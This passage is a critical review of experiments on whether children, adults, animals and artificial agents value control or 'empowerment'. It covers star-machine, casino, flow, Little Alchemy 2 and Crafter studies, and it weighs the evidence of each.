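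However, this result depends on how one reconstructs what participants believed at each step. Dai and colleagues tried 12 reconstructions, and the typical improvement from adding representational empowerment was close to zero. Participants also repeated their previous choice of detail on 67% of steps, so habit explains much of their behaviour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people seek this kind of empowerment.

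Dai and colleagues also ran simulations whose results seem to contradict Gopnik's thesis, but only because they used a simplified measure of empowerment. They scored how well agents recovered the true causal diagram on new tasks, with 1 as a perfect score. Agents that used ordinary empowerment to choose both the level of detail and the experiments scored 0.12, while agents that chose at random scored 0.37. Agents that used representational empowerment for the detail and ordinary empowerment for the experiments scored 0.70. The measure of ordinary empowerment counted the number of possible readings without subtracting noise, so it always favoured the finest readings, which were the noisiest in this test. Real channel capacity would have penalised those readings.

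### What toddlers learn from other people's actions

Gopnik's best evidence that actions have a special role in causal learning comes from an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues with 24-month-olds. The children watched a hand push a toy car against a block, which made a light come on. Pushing the car against a second block had no effect. When the researchers asked them to turn on the light, the children pushed the car against the correct block.

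Other children saw the car move by itself and the light come on in the same way. They learned to look towards the light when the car moved, so they had noticed the correlation, but they did not push the car to turn on the light. Gopnik adds that children begin to infer causes from correlations alone at about age four.

This supports the idea that toddlers learn causes from actions before they learn them from other events. Whether empowerment is the reason is less clear, because the children were watching someone else act, though Gopnik suggests that they map other people's actions onto their own. They might also be better at imitating people than cars. The children used what they had learned only after an adult had asked for the light, so the experiment does not show that they wanted control for its own sake.

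### The star machines

Yiu and colleagues designed two experiments to separate control from variety. In Study 1, 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults watched three machines turn medium-sized stars into new ones. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot, and participants saw three stars come out of each slot.

- The graded machine produced a large, medium or small star to match the slot.
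- The constant machine always produced the same size, which was large for some participants and medium for others.
- The random machine produced all three sizes, regardless of the slot.

If the action is the choice of slot and the outcome is the size of the star, the graded machine provides log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. The constant and random machines provide none, the first because the star's size never varies and the second because the choice of slot doesn't affect it. If doing nothing also counts as an action, empowerment rises to 2 bits for the graded machine and 1 bit for each of the other two.

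The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for a star smaller than any so far. They also tested whether participants would apply what they had learned to new objects by asking them to make hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness.

In Study 2, 66 children of the same ages and 60 adults chose which slots to use during the demonstration. The slot controlled the star's size on one machine and its brightness on the other, while the other property varied at random. The table shows how often participants chose a correct slot in some of the tests. The chance level for the hats in Study 1 is the average over the three sizes.

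| Task | Children | Adults | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: extra-small star | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Study 1: hats of three sizes | 56% | 87% | 22% |
| Study 1: dim light bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |
| Study 2: extra-bright star | 42% | 70% | 13% |
| Study 2: large hat | 59% | 72% | 17% |
| Study 2: bright light bulb | 55% | 77% | 17% |

Both groups did better than chance on every task. Many of the children had therefore learned what each machine controlled and could apply this knowledge to objects they had not seen the machine make. But each task specified a result that only a suitable machine could reliably produce, so someone who cared only about following the instructions would make the same choices as someone who valued empowerment.

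The same problem affects the preferences in Study 2. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children chose the one that controlled size, and when asked about brighter things, 71% chose the one that controlled brightness. An observer who sees both features would calculate an empowerment of 1.58 bits for either machine, so the machines differ in empowerment only if someone specifies which feature matters. The question specified the feature, and most children chose sensibly given that information.

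Participants in Study 1 also answered a more open question about which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which they would keep if they could simply have more things to play with. For work, 75% of adults chose the graded machine. Among children, 49% chose the graded machine, 31% the constant machine and 20% the random one. Empowerment cannot explain any preference between the constant and random machines, since both offer zero bits, but a preference for reliable results could.

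For play, 59% of adults still chose the graded machine, but only 31% of children did, about the share expected by chance. With 80 children, the true share could plausibly be from 21% to 41%, which rules out a preference as strong as the adults' but not a slight one. Both groups also chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain. Children might also just enjoy surprises, which the random machine would keep providing after they had learned how it worked.

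Playing is the closest of these situations to having no assigned goal, so the children's answers count against the idea that they generally seek empowerment when left to themselves. But many of them may not have understood that the graded machine gave them more control, since fewer than half chose the right slot for the extra-small star. The question was also about having things to play with, so some children may have been choosing toys instead of a machine to operate. A better test would be to let the children use all three machines freely, then compare the choices of those who had learned how the machines worked with the choices of those who had not.

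## Experiments on choice and control in animals and adults

The children lost nothing by choosing one star machine over another. To test more strictly whether control has value in itself, experimenters can keep the reward equal and see whether an animal or a person still prefers the situation with more control, or gives something up to get it.

### Free choice at equal reward

Catania and Sagvolden reported in 1980 that pigeons preferred several keys that could produce grain to only one, even though the extra keys earned them no more grain. Suzuki later reported that monkeys also preferred free choice to forced choice. Neither preference has to involve empowerment. If every key produces the same grain, extra keys give the bird no more influence over what it eats, so they add empowerment only if the bird's sensor also registers which key it pecked.

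People show a similar preference. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, cite several studies, two of them by Leotti and Delgado, in which participants preferred symbols that led to a free choice over symbols that led to a computer's choice. In Leotti and Delgado's brain scans, a cue signaling a free choice produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that often responds to expected rewards, than a cue signaling no choice. Mistry and Liljeholm point out that participants may have disliked having a computer overrule the choice they had in mind, or may have paid less attention when they had nothing to decide.

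Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot found in 2017 that people often kept a decision for themselves when delegating it would have earned them more. They may have valued control, but they may also have been overconfident. Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed the benefit of choosing well in their 2026 paper *Choosing (not) to choose*. Each of their 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between two lotteries, while a program adjusted the top prize of one lottery to find the point where the participant liked both equally. The researchers then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between these two lotteries instead of letting another person choose. Someone who likes both equally gains nothing by choosing well, so any payment must have another reason.

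On average, participants would pay 5.0% of the lotteries' expected value to choose for themselves. About 54% would pay to choose (14% of the expected value on average), 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to avoid choosing (9% on average). Misjudged indifference explains little of the 5.0% average, because the half of the sample with highly consistent choices would pay 5.6%.

When participants could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person, the average payment to keep control fell by half. A drive for empowerment does not predict this, because participants who delegate lose all influence over the choice of lottery in both cases. Much of the payment therefore seems to reflect reluctance to let another person decide. The rest could reflect a preference for control, but if everyone shared that drive, it would still be necessary to explain why a quarter of the participants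 would pay to give up control.

### Instrumental divergence

An agent can have a choice without having influence, because its options may all lead to the same results. To separate the two, Mimi Liljeholm and her colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, study instrumental divergence, the distance between the outcome distributions of the available actions. *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) illustrates its use with an animal that can get food with one action and water with another. The animal may be equally hungry and thirsty now, but after a large meal it will want water and can switch actions to get it. If both actions produced the same mixture of food and water, switching would not help.

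For two actions with outcome distributions P₁ and P₂, the formula is

ID = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o)/P*(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o)/P*(o)],

where the sums run over the outcomes o, and P* = ½(P₁ + P₂) is the average of the two distributions. Mathematicians call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Each sum measures how far one action's outcome distribution is from the pooled distribution of both. As in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the average of these distances is the mutual information between action and outcome, in this case for an agent that picks both actions equally often. One-step empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all action probabilities, so it is never smaller than instrumental divergence. With two actions, the values are usually close. In the two-action example used to illustrate the algorithm, empowerment is 0.322 bits and instrumental divergence is 0.311 bits.

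### Choosing a room in a casino

Mistry and Liljeholm asked 24 students to play slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. One kind of machine gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time, and the other kind gave blue and red tokens in the same proportions. At the start of each block, the student chose between two rooms with two machines each, and then played six times in the chosen room. A mixed room had one machine of each kind, so its divergence was 0.7 bits. This is also its one-step empowerment, because the two machines are symmetric and choosing them with equal probability is therefore optimal. A matching room had two machines of the same kind, so its divergence was zero.

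The money was imaginary, and the value of each colour changed every few blocks. The table compares the pay per play with the strength of the students' preference, measured as how far their choices were from chance on average, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Matching room, either machine | Mixed room, average | Mixed room, better machine | Distance from chance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $1.70 | $1.70 | 1.02, favouring the mixed room |
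| $1.60 | $1.95 | $2.30 | 1.20, favouring the mixed room |
| $2.30 | $1.95 | $2.30 | 0.34, not significant |

When all machines paid the same, students clearly preferred the mixed room. Mistry and Liljeholm also argue that students gave up money for control, because they did not significantly prefer the matching room even when its average pay was higher. But a student in the mixed room could have earned just as much by always playing the better machine. This also explains the strong preference for the mixed room when the matching room paid less, since the better machine in the mixed room paid $0.70 more. These two rows therefore provide no evidence that anyone gave up money for control.

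The preference at equal pay is harder to dismiss, but control had a practical use there too. Token values always changed after the student had committed to a room. If they changed from equal to unequal, a student in the mixed room could switch to the $2.30 machine, while in a matching room both machines would pay $2.30 or both would pay $1.60. Average earnings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of room, but students could reasonably have expected the mixed room to protect them. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might weaken or disappear if token values never changed.

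The mixed room also offered three colours of token instead of two, so students might have preferred it for its variety. In a second experiment, with another 24 students, one room in each pair was on "auto-play", where the computer alternated between the two machines. Auto-play preserves the variety of tokens but removes control. Students chose the mixed room at chance when the computer played it, and more often when they could play it themselves (d = 0.49).

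This comparison does not rule out variety as an explanation, because the alternative to an auto-play mixed room was a self-play matching room. Students who liked both variety and self-play had a reason to choose either one. A better test is whether students preferred self-play more strongly when their choices made a difference. Their preference was stronger between two mixed rooms than between two matching rooms (d = 0.45, p = 0.039). This is the best evidence in the experiment that people value influence as well as choice, but it comes from only 24 students.

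### Control as part of a room's value

In 2020 Norton and Liljeholm, in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, repeated the casino task with 26 people in a brain scanner, this time for real money. They modelled the value of a room as

value = expected money + w × ID,

with a weight w fitted to each person. They compared this with a model that counted only average pay and one that also took account of how often the person picked the better machine. When a mixed room with self-play was available, the model with divergence fitted best. Its average score on a criterion that penalises extra parameters was 18.7, compared with 22.3 for average pay and 21.1 for the model that allowed for the better machine (lower is better). When neither room offered control, the simple money model did better.

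Accounting for the better machine resolves one of the objections to the earlier experiment. However, all three models used the token values from the previous round, so none included the benefit of adapting if the values changed. The weight w may therefore measure how useful people expected control to be. This is consistent with Liljeholm's suggestion that divergence has acquired value in itself because it is beneficial in the long run.

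In the scans, activity in the ventromedial and rostrolateral prefrontal cortex varied with the difference between the rooms' values, including the term for divergence, but only when control was available. Earlier studies had linked the ventromedial region to the value of goods as different as food and money, and the rostrolateral region is active when people explore deliberately. The results fit the idea that the brain values control and money on a common scale, but they do not isolate control, because the model's value combined the two. In the ventromedial region, the model's advantage over the one that allowed for the better machine fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Norton and Liljeholm also warn about a correlation in the right supramarginal gyrus, because a sample of this size would detect a correlation of that strength only about half the time.

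Other scanning studies changed who made a choice but didn't measure how much influence the choice had. In *When the Choice Is Ours*, Forstmann, Wolfensteller and colleagues (2008) found that a brain region called the rostral cingulate zone became active when a situation clearly offered the most options. In *Agency Modulates the Lateral and Medial Prefrontal Cortex Responses*, Xue, He and colleagues (2013) had people play a card game and found that they bet different amounts depending on whether they or a computer guessed where the winning card was. If the card's position is random, neither guess affects the chance of winning, so this effect concerns the feeling of control, not empowerment.

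### Flow

In psychology, flow is complete absorption in an activity. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022), partly inspired by empowerment, proposes that flow increases with I(M;E), the mutual information between the means, M, and the end, E. In a darts game, M could be whether the dart hits the bullseye, and E whether the player wins a prize.

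In the main task, a tile appeared on a screen and participants tried to press the space bar before it vanished. A hit usually brought a jackpot of 10 cents. The program secretly fixed the hit rate by showing the tile for either 250 milliseconds, too short for almost anyone to hit it, or 750 milliseconds, which made it easy. Two experiments, with 365 and 249 participants, varied the hit rate from 20% to 80% and the chance of a jackpot after a hit from 60% to 100%. Participants rated how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive each version was, and these ratings rose with I(M;E). In the second experiment, when I(M;E) was higher, participants also responded faster and more consistently and were more likely to want to play that version again, but their ratings of enjoyment did not rise significantly.

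But M is the result of an action, not the action itself, so I(M;E) can differ greatly from empowerment. Suppose every hit brings a jackpot and every miss brings nothing. The player can either press or not press, and the sensor shows whether a jackpot arrives.

| Hit rate when the player presses | I(M;E), bits | Empowerment, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.62 |

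I(M;E) is highest when the player is least sure of hitting the tile, whereas empowerment keeps rising as pressing becomes more reliable. Across all combinations of hit rate and jackpot chance, the fitted flow ratings correlated with I(M;E) at 0.88.

Two further experiments distinguish more clearly between I(M;E) and empowerment. In one, with about 240 participants, half of all attempts hit the tile and earned a jackpot. A miss cost nothing in one version, always cost 2 cents in another, and in a "mixture" version cost nothing or 2 cents with equal probability. The random penalty raises I(M;E) from 1 to 1.5 bits but leaves empowerment at 0.32 bits, because the player cannot influence whether a miss costs anything. Participants reported the most flow in the mixture version. In the other experiment, 397 people played two hand games against a computer that chose at random. They reported more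 flow in Rock, Paper, Scissors, where I(M;E) is 1.58 bits, than in Odds vs. Evens, where it is 1 bit. Players cannot change their chance of winning against a random opponent, so empowerment over the result is zero in both games.

Among 941 people who either played the tile game or watched it, flow rose with the mutual information for players but not for watchers. Together, the experiments suggest that people become absorbed when they take part in something whose result is uncertain and then becomes clear. Melnikoff and colleagues use the example of slot machines, which fit this description but give the player almost no control.

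### Separating a drive for control from its rivals

People might prefer control out of habit. Having options usually helps in everyday life, so they may have learned to keep their options open without checking whether doing so helps in a particular experiment. Alternatively, control may have become pleasant through its association with many different rewards, as money does. In a short experiment with adults, both explanations predict the same choices as an intrinsic drive would. Infants who smile at a mobile they can move have had much less time to form such associations.

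Information seeking may also explain some of these results. In *Foraging for the self*, Perrykkad, Robinson and Hohwy (2022) argue that people sometimes choose environments that let them manage their uncertainty about what their actions do. This probably explains little of the casino results, because students practised until they could estimate every machine's probabilities to within 0.2. It better explains flow, which Melnikoff and colleagues think may steer people towards things they can learn.

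Boredom is harder to rule out as an explanation. Di Domenico and Ryan note that people become bored when an activity offers too little novelty for their skill and knowledge. People have nothing to decide during the six plays in a matching room, or at any point on auto-play, so they might prefer playing a mixed room themselves just because it gives them something to think about.

A casino experiment could test most of these explanations at once. Participants would know that the tokens had equal, fixed values, so control would have no practical use. Rooms without control would replay another participant's tokens to keep the variety the same, and would include an unrelated puzzle to prevent boredom. Participants would learn the machines thoroughly beforehand and pay real money for their preferred room. If rooms offered several levels of empowerment, researchers could also check whether people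 paid more for each additional bit.

Even this design would not rule out habits that adults formed before the experiment. Researchers could instead raise animals in an environment where the animals controlled lights or sounds but never got better food by doing so, and then test whether they preferred more control. The animals would need some control from the start, because having none might produce learned helplessness.

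Most existing tasks also have a horizon of one step. A participant presses a button, sees the result and starts again from the same situation, so the tasks cannot show whether people care about influence further ahead. Suppose two rooms each contain two buttons that produce different tokens. The first room resets after each press, while in the second each press leads to a new pair of buttons, so three presses can end in any of eight tokens. One-step empowerment is 1 bit in both rooms, but three-step empowerment, counting only the last token, is 1 bit in the first room and 3 bits in the second. Someone who sought empowerment over three steps would therefore prefer the second room, while someone who wanted only immediate control would have no reason to prefer either.

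## Free play by children, adults and artificial agents

Researchers can use longer games to test whether people care about influence several steps ahead, because what a player makes early on determines what they can do later. They have analysed data from two such games, in which nobody set the players a goal or paid them for results. One dataset covers nearly 30,000 people who played an online alchemy game. The other covers 50 children and adults who played Crafter, along with artificial agents in the same world.

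### An alchemy game with 720 elements

In Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and tries to combine two elements at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. New elements stay in the player's inventory permanently. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about 1.3%) produce anything.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 people who began playing in June 2019. Players made 158 attempts and found 51 elements on average, and nine found all 720.

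In the study, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can help make. The human element can help make 83 others, while the alien element can help make only a UFO. This measure resembles counting reachable outcomes in a deterministic world, but it depends on the whole game instead of the player's situation. The human element's empowerment is 83 even if the player has few of the elements it combines with or has already made most of the results.

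Players do not know these numbers and have to guess from what the words mean. To approximate their guesses, Brändle and colleagues represented each element by a vector learned from the text of Wikipedia. They trained one neural network to predict whether a pair would work and another to predict what it would make. The value of a pair is then

value = p(works) × Σ p(i) E(i), summed over all elements i,

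where p(i) is the predicted probability that the pair makes element i, and E(i) is the number of elements the networks expect i to lead to. Suppose a pair has an 80% chance of working and is equally likely to make something that leads to 83 elements or something that leads to one. Its value is 0.8 × 42 = 33.6. The networks learned from parts of the game's actual rules, but the researchers used only predictions for pairs outside the training data, and they report that the predictions matched people's intuitions in a separate experiment.

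The main rival explanation was that players try elements they have seldom used. Brändle and colleagues gave each element an uncertainty value of √(log T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has used the element. They compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen, and calculated how well each measure predicted the choice.

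They also built two smaller versions of the game, each with 345 elements, and recruited participants online. Tiny Alchemy kept the original names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels used the same rules with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Flut". In the table, a positive weight means players favoured pairs that scored higher on that measure.

| | Little Alchemy 2 | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
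|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 158 | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 51 | 89 | 28 |
| Weight on empowerment | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Players of the original game also strongly preferred elements they had just used. This is partly because elements stay in the play area after a failed attempt, but players of Tiny Alchemy, which has no play area, had the same preference. Accounting for this preference did not reduce the weight on empowerment.

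Players may simply have been choosing pairs that would work rather than empowering ones, since a pair that makes nothing has no empowerment. Brändle and colleagues repeated the comparison with random pairs that matched the player's choice in whether they worked. Using the true number of elements each result leads to, they found a weight on empowerment of 0.08, or 0.06 after allowing for recent use. These weights are not strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38, which used predicted values, but they suggest that much of the apparent preference for empowerment was a preference for success. Some preference for empowerment remained, although with millions of attempts even a very small effect is statistically significant.

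Brändle and colleagues conclude that removing the meaning of the elements in Tiny Pixels eliminated the drive for empowerment. But without that meaning, players could not know which combinations would be empowering, so their choices would look the same whether or not they wanted empowerment. The comparison shows that people need knowledge to find empowering elements, but it does not show that their motives changed.

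### Options as a means to more elements

A player who only wants to find many elements also has a good reason to make empowering ones first. The matched comparison rules out the explanation that players care only about the next success, but not that they plan ahead to find more elements. This second explanation applies even more to Tiny Alchemy, where players earned 10 cents for every new element.

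The same explanation fits the finding that people were more likely to continue playing after making empowering elements, while recent successes in themselves made them slightly more likely to stop. Someone who values options would behave this way, but so would someone who wants to find new elements and sees that many are left.

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave four language models from 2024 the rules of Little Alchemy 2 and 500 attempts each. OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements on average, while people found 42 in the same number of attempts and the other three models found between 9 and 35. When Pan and colleagues analysed the choices in much the same way as Brändle and colleagues, o1 had a higher weight on empowerment than people did, and the other models had weights near zero. Nobody had trained o1 to seek empowerment in this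 game. It may have inferred that useful elements lead to more discoveries, or it may have learned from guides to the game in its training data. In either case, a player can have a high weight on empowerment without valuing it for its own sake.

An experiment could separate the two motives by telling players how many attempts they have left. Suppose a player has one attempt left and can make either a human or an alien. Either would add one element to the collection, so a player who wants only a large collection has no reason to prefer the human. A player who values options in themselves would still prefer the human, but so might a player who has formed a habit of making useful elements.

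Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other motives could explain their data. Players might want to learn how the game works, or set themselves goals such as making a solar cell.

### Choosing hard games over controllable ones

In the alchemy game, empowering elements also help players make progress. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, studied a situation in which more challenge meant less control. Their 52 adult participants watched 25 dots move across a screen and pressed a key as each crossed a line. Faster dots were harder to hit. Participants chose freely from 7 or 64 games and received a fixed hourly wage regardless of their choices or scores. They had to play at least 70 games and for at least 20 minutes.

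Participants usually started with easy games and moved on to harder ones, so their scores fell over the session. Most tried even the fastest games, where people hit only about 10% of the dots. They repeated games far more often than expected by chance, especially challenging ones. When they could ask for a new sequence of dots at the same speed, they tended to do so after playing well and to repeat the old sequence after playing badly. Baranes and colleagues conclude that participants wanted both to know the range of games and to get better at them.

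An agent that maximised its control over the dots would do the opposite. In a game slow enough for the player to hit or skip any dot at will, the player can produce 2²⁵ patterns of hits and misses, and so has 25 bits of empowerment. If an attempted hit succeeds only one time in ten, each dot contributes about 0.055 bits and the whole game about 1.4. Participants therefore gave up control within a game to try something harder.

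This does not rule out a longer-term interest in control, because practice might let people master faster games later. But participants' estimates of their own progress were unrelated to their actual progress (r = 0.10) and instead followed their average score (r = 0.58). Choosing one game did not remove any others from the menu, so the experiment does not test whether people try to keep their options open.

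### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2026), published in November in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared people and agents in the same world. It analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12, recruited at a museum, and 24 adults from a university campus. The participants watched a video about the controls and then played a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. They saw no score and were given no objective. Children took an average of over 1,300 actions and adults over 2,700.

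The researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, using 13 random starting points per kind. APT agents earned rewards for visiting varied states, NovelD agents for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones, and Reward agents for achievements such as making a tool. A fourth kind acted at random.

Lidayan and colleagues scored exploration in five ways. They counted the achievements a player ever reached and the average number reached per episode (an episode ends when the character dies). They also measured how broadly and how deeply the player progressed through the tree of achievements, and how much of the map the player visited.

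| Group | Source of reward | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | None | Ahead of children on all scores but breadth, and of APT and NovelD on all five |
| Children | None | Similar to NovelD, but visited more of the map |
| Reward | Achievements, and a little for health | Ahead of children and level with adults on achievements per episode |
| NovelD | Unfamiliar states | Ahead of APT on all scores but breadth |
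| APT | Varied states | Behind children on all scores but breadth |
| Random | None | Last on almost every score |

The researchers did not reward any agent for empowerment because they judged that calculating it at this scale would take too much computation. The SEE algorithm in *Scaling Empowered Agents* trains on estimated empowerment in a version of Crafter, but with a different setup and far more experience, so its scores are not directly comparable.

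Lidayan and colleagues calculated state entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's record to find out what might have motivated the players. Their measure of information gain was higher when the player tried unfamiliar actions. For empowerment, they calculated the one-step value for each state and added up the values.

Among adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all correlated with progress through the achievements. Among children, entropy and empowerment correlated with overall progress, but information gain did not. The researchers suggest that children may try many actions that have no effect, which yields information without achievements. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint about the same players, found no significant correlation between information gain and progress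 in adults either. The definitions of the three quantities did not change between the papers, so the adult result for information gain seems sensitive to the details of the analysis.

People's information gain fell from one episode to the next as they ran out of new things to try. Entropy rose quickly in every group and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

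### Why wider exploration raises the empowerment total

The contrast between entropy and empowerment could arise without any change in motive. Suppose a player divides their time equally among 64 states, each with 1 bit of empowerment. The entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits and the summed empowerment is 64 bits. If the player goes on to explore 128 such states equally, entropy rises only to 7 bits, while summed empowerment doubles to 128. Entropy levels off because it grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while summed empowerment grows in proportion to that number. This would also explain why Lidayan and colleagues found that empowerment rose more steeply among players with high entropy.

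Progress in the game also adds states. The researchers described a state by the object in front of the player, the contents of the inventory and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. Making a pickaxe therefore counts as an achievement and also creates a new set of states by changing the inventory. Players who played for the full 20 minutes had more opportunity to raise both their achievement count and their empowerment total, whatever their goals were.

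Another problem is that the estimates depend on what each player happened to observe. If a player had never tried an action in some state, the researchers treated all next states as equally likely. They intended this to give unexplored states low empowerment, and a state where the player has tried nothing does get zero. But if the player presses one button once and nothing happens, that action now has a certain result while the untried actions still have random ones. If the random results cover 100 states, the estimated empowerment is about 0.96 bits, even though the player has had no effect on anything. The estimate returns to zero only after the player has tried every button without effect. Under this rule, a player can get a high total by briefly visiting many states.

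Chance events can also look like control, as they did with the screen of random pictures. If a zombie steps in front of the player the first time they press a button in some state, the estimate counts the zombie's appearance as a reliable result of pressing that button.

The total also differs from what an empowerment-seeking agent would maximise. Such an agent might find one highly empowered state and remain in it, as the simulated pendulum did when it balanced upright. Its total would then be low, because the sum counts each state only once, however long the player stays there. The one-step horizon also misses preparation, such as collecting wood for a table.

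Information gain has the opposite bias, because the researchers averaged it per action instead of adding it up. Under their formula, trying 100 new combinations of state and action once each gives 100 bits, or 1 bit per action. Trying each twice gives about 158 bits in total but only 0.79 per action. A player who explores further while repeating useful actions can therefore score lower on information gain. This averaging may partly explain why information gain had a weaker link with children's progress.

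### Motive and prior knowledge

The positive correlation between empowerment and progress is weak evidence that empowerment drives exploration, because almost any motive that leads a player to explore widely would produce it. NovelD, for example, received rewards only for novelty, yet its empowerment by this measure was higher than the children's. Finding no correlation would have been much stronger evidence against the idea.

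Lidayan and colleagues nonetheless write that human performance "appeared to be driven by empowerment" as well as by the other two objectives. Yiu and colleagues cite the alchemy game as evidence that empowerment characterises adult exploration well, and say their group has shown the same for children. "Characterises" is defensible for the alchemy game, because the researchers predicted individual choices between alternatives. The correlations in Crafter show only that people who got further also experienced more control.

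The adults' lead over the agents does not show what motivated the adults either. The agents had several hundred times as much experience of the game, but they began without knowing what a tree or an axe was for. Most of the children and just over half of the adults had also played Minecraft, although the researchers found that this made little difference to their performance. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the agents object labels instead of raw images, so an agent could tell a tree from a stone but still had to learn that trees provide wood.

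Participants found more than three times as many elements in Tiny Alchemy, where they could recognise them, as in Tiny Pixels, where they could not, though the rules and pay were the same. This suggests that knowledge of the world can make a large difference. A version of Crafter with unrecognisable objects would show how much of the adults' lead remains without that knowledge.

Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are also sensitive to the choice of state description. APT had lower entropy than the other trained agents, even though its reward was meant to increase entropy. They suggest that APT sought variety in the full game input, including details that their simplified description left out. They chose that description to match what people probably notice and can control, so it may favour people in the comparison.

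A stronger test would use the game's actual rules to calculate empowerment several steps ahead. Researchers could then look for moments when the most empowering action differs from both the most novel action and the one that leads most quickly to an achievement, and see which one players choose.

### Children who talk about their goals

Some players talked to themselves during the game, which gives more direct evidence of what they were trying to do. Children spoke about 16 words a minute and adults about 8. Lidayan and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to decide whether each utterance expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", or a question. They included only the 10 children and 12 adults with at least five utterances. On average, 21% of the children's utterances expressed goals, compared with 10% of the adults'.

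Children who expressed goals in a larger share of their utterances reached more achievements per episode (r = 0.80, p = 0.005). The share of questions was unrelated to exploration, and the researchers found no link between goals and exploration in adults.

With only 10 children, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. The p-value is also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Testing goals and questions against five scores in two age groups would make 20 comparisons, and a simple correction for that many would raise the p-value to 0.10. Lidayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say that a larger preregistered study should check it.

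They also point out that the direction of causation is unclear. Stating goals might help children concentrate, or children who are more eager to explore might talk about their goals more. Progress can also give a child new goals to mention. One of the examples is "now I can get some stones", which a child would say only after gaining the means to get them.

If children explore by setting themselves goals, this could explain their empowerment totals without a separate drive for control. A child who wants meat and then stones will learn to control more of the world along the way. Some of the goals they voice also have little to do with control. In one example from the 2025 preprint, GPT-3.5 classified "um maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die" as a goal.
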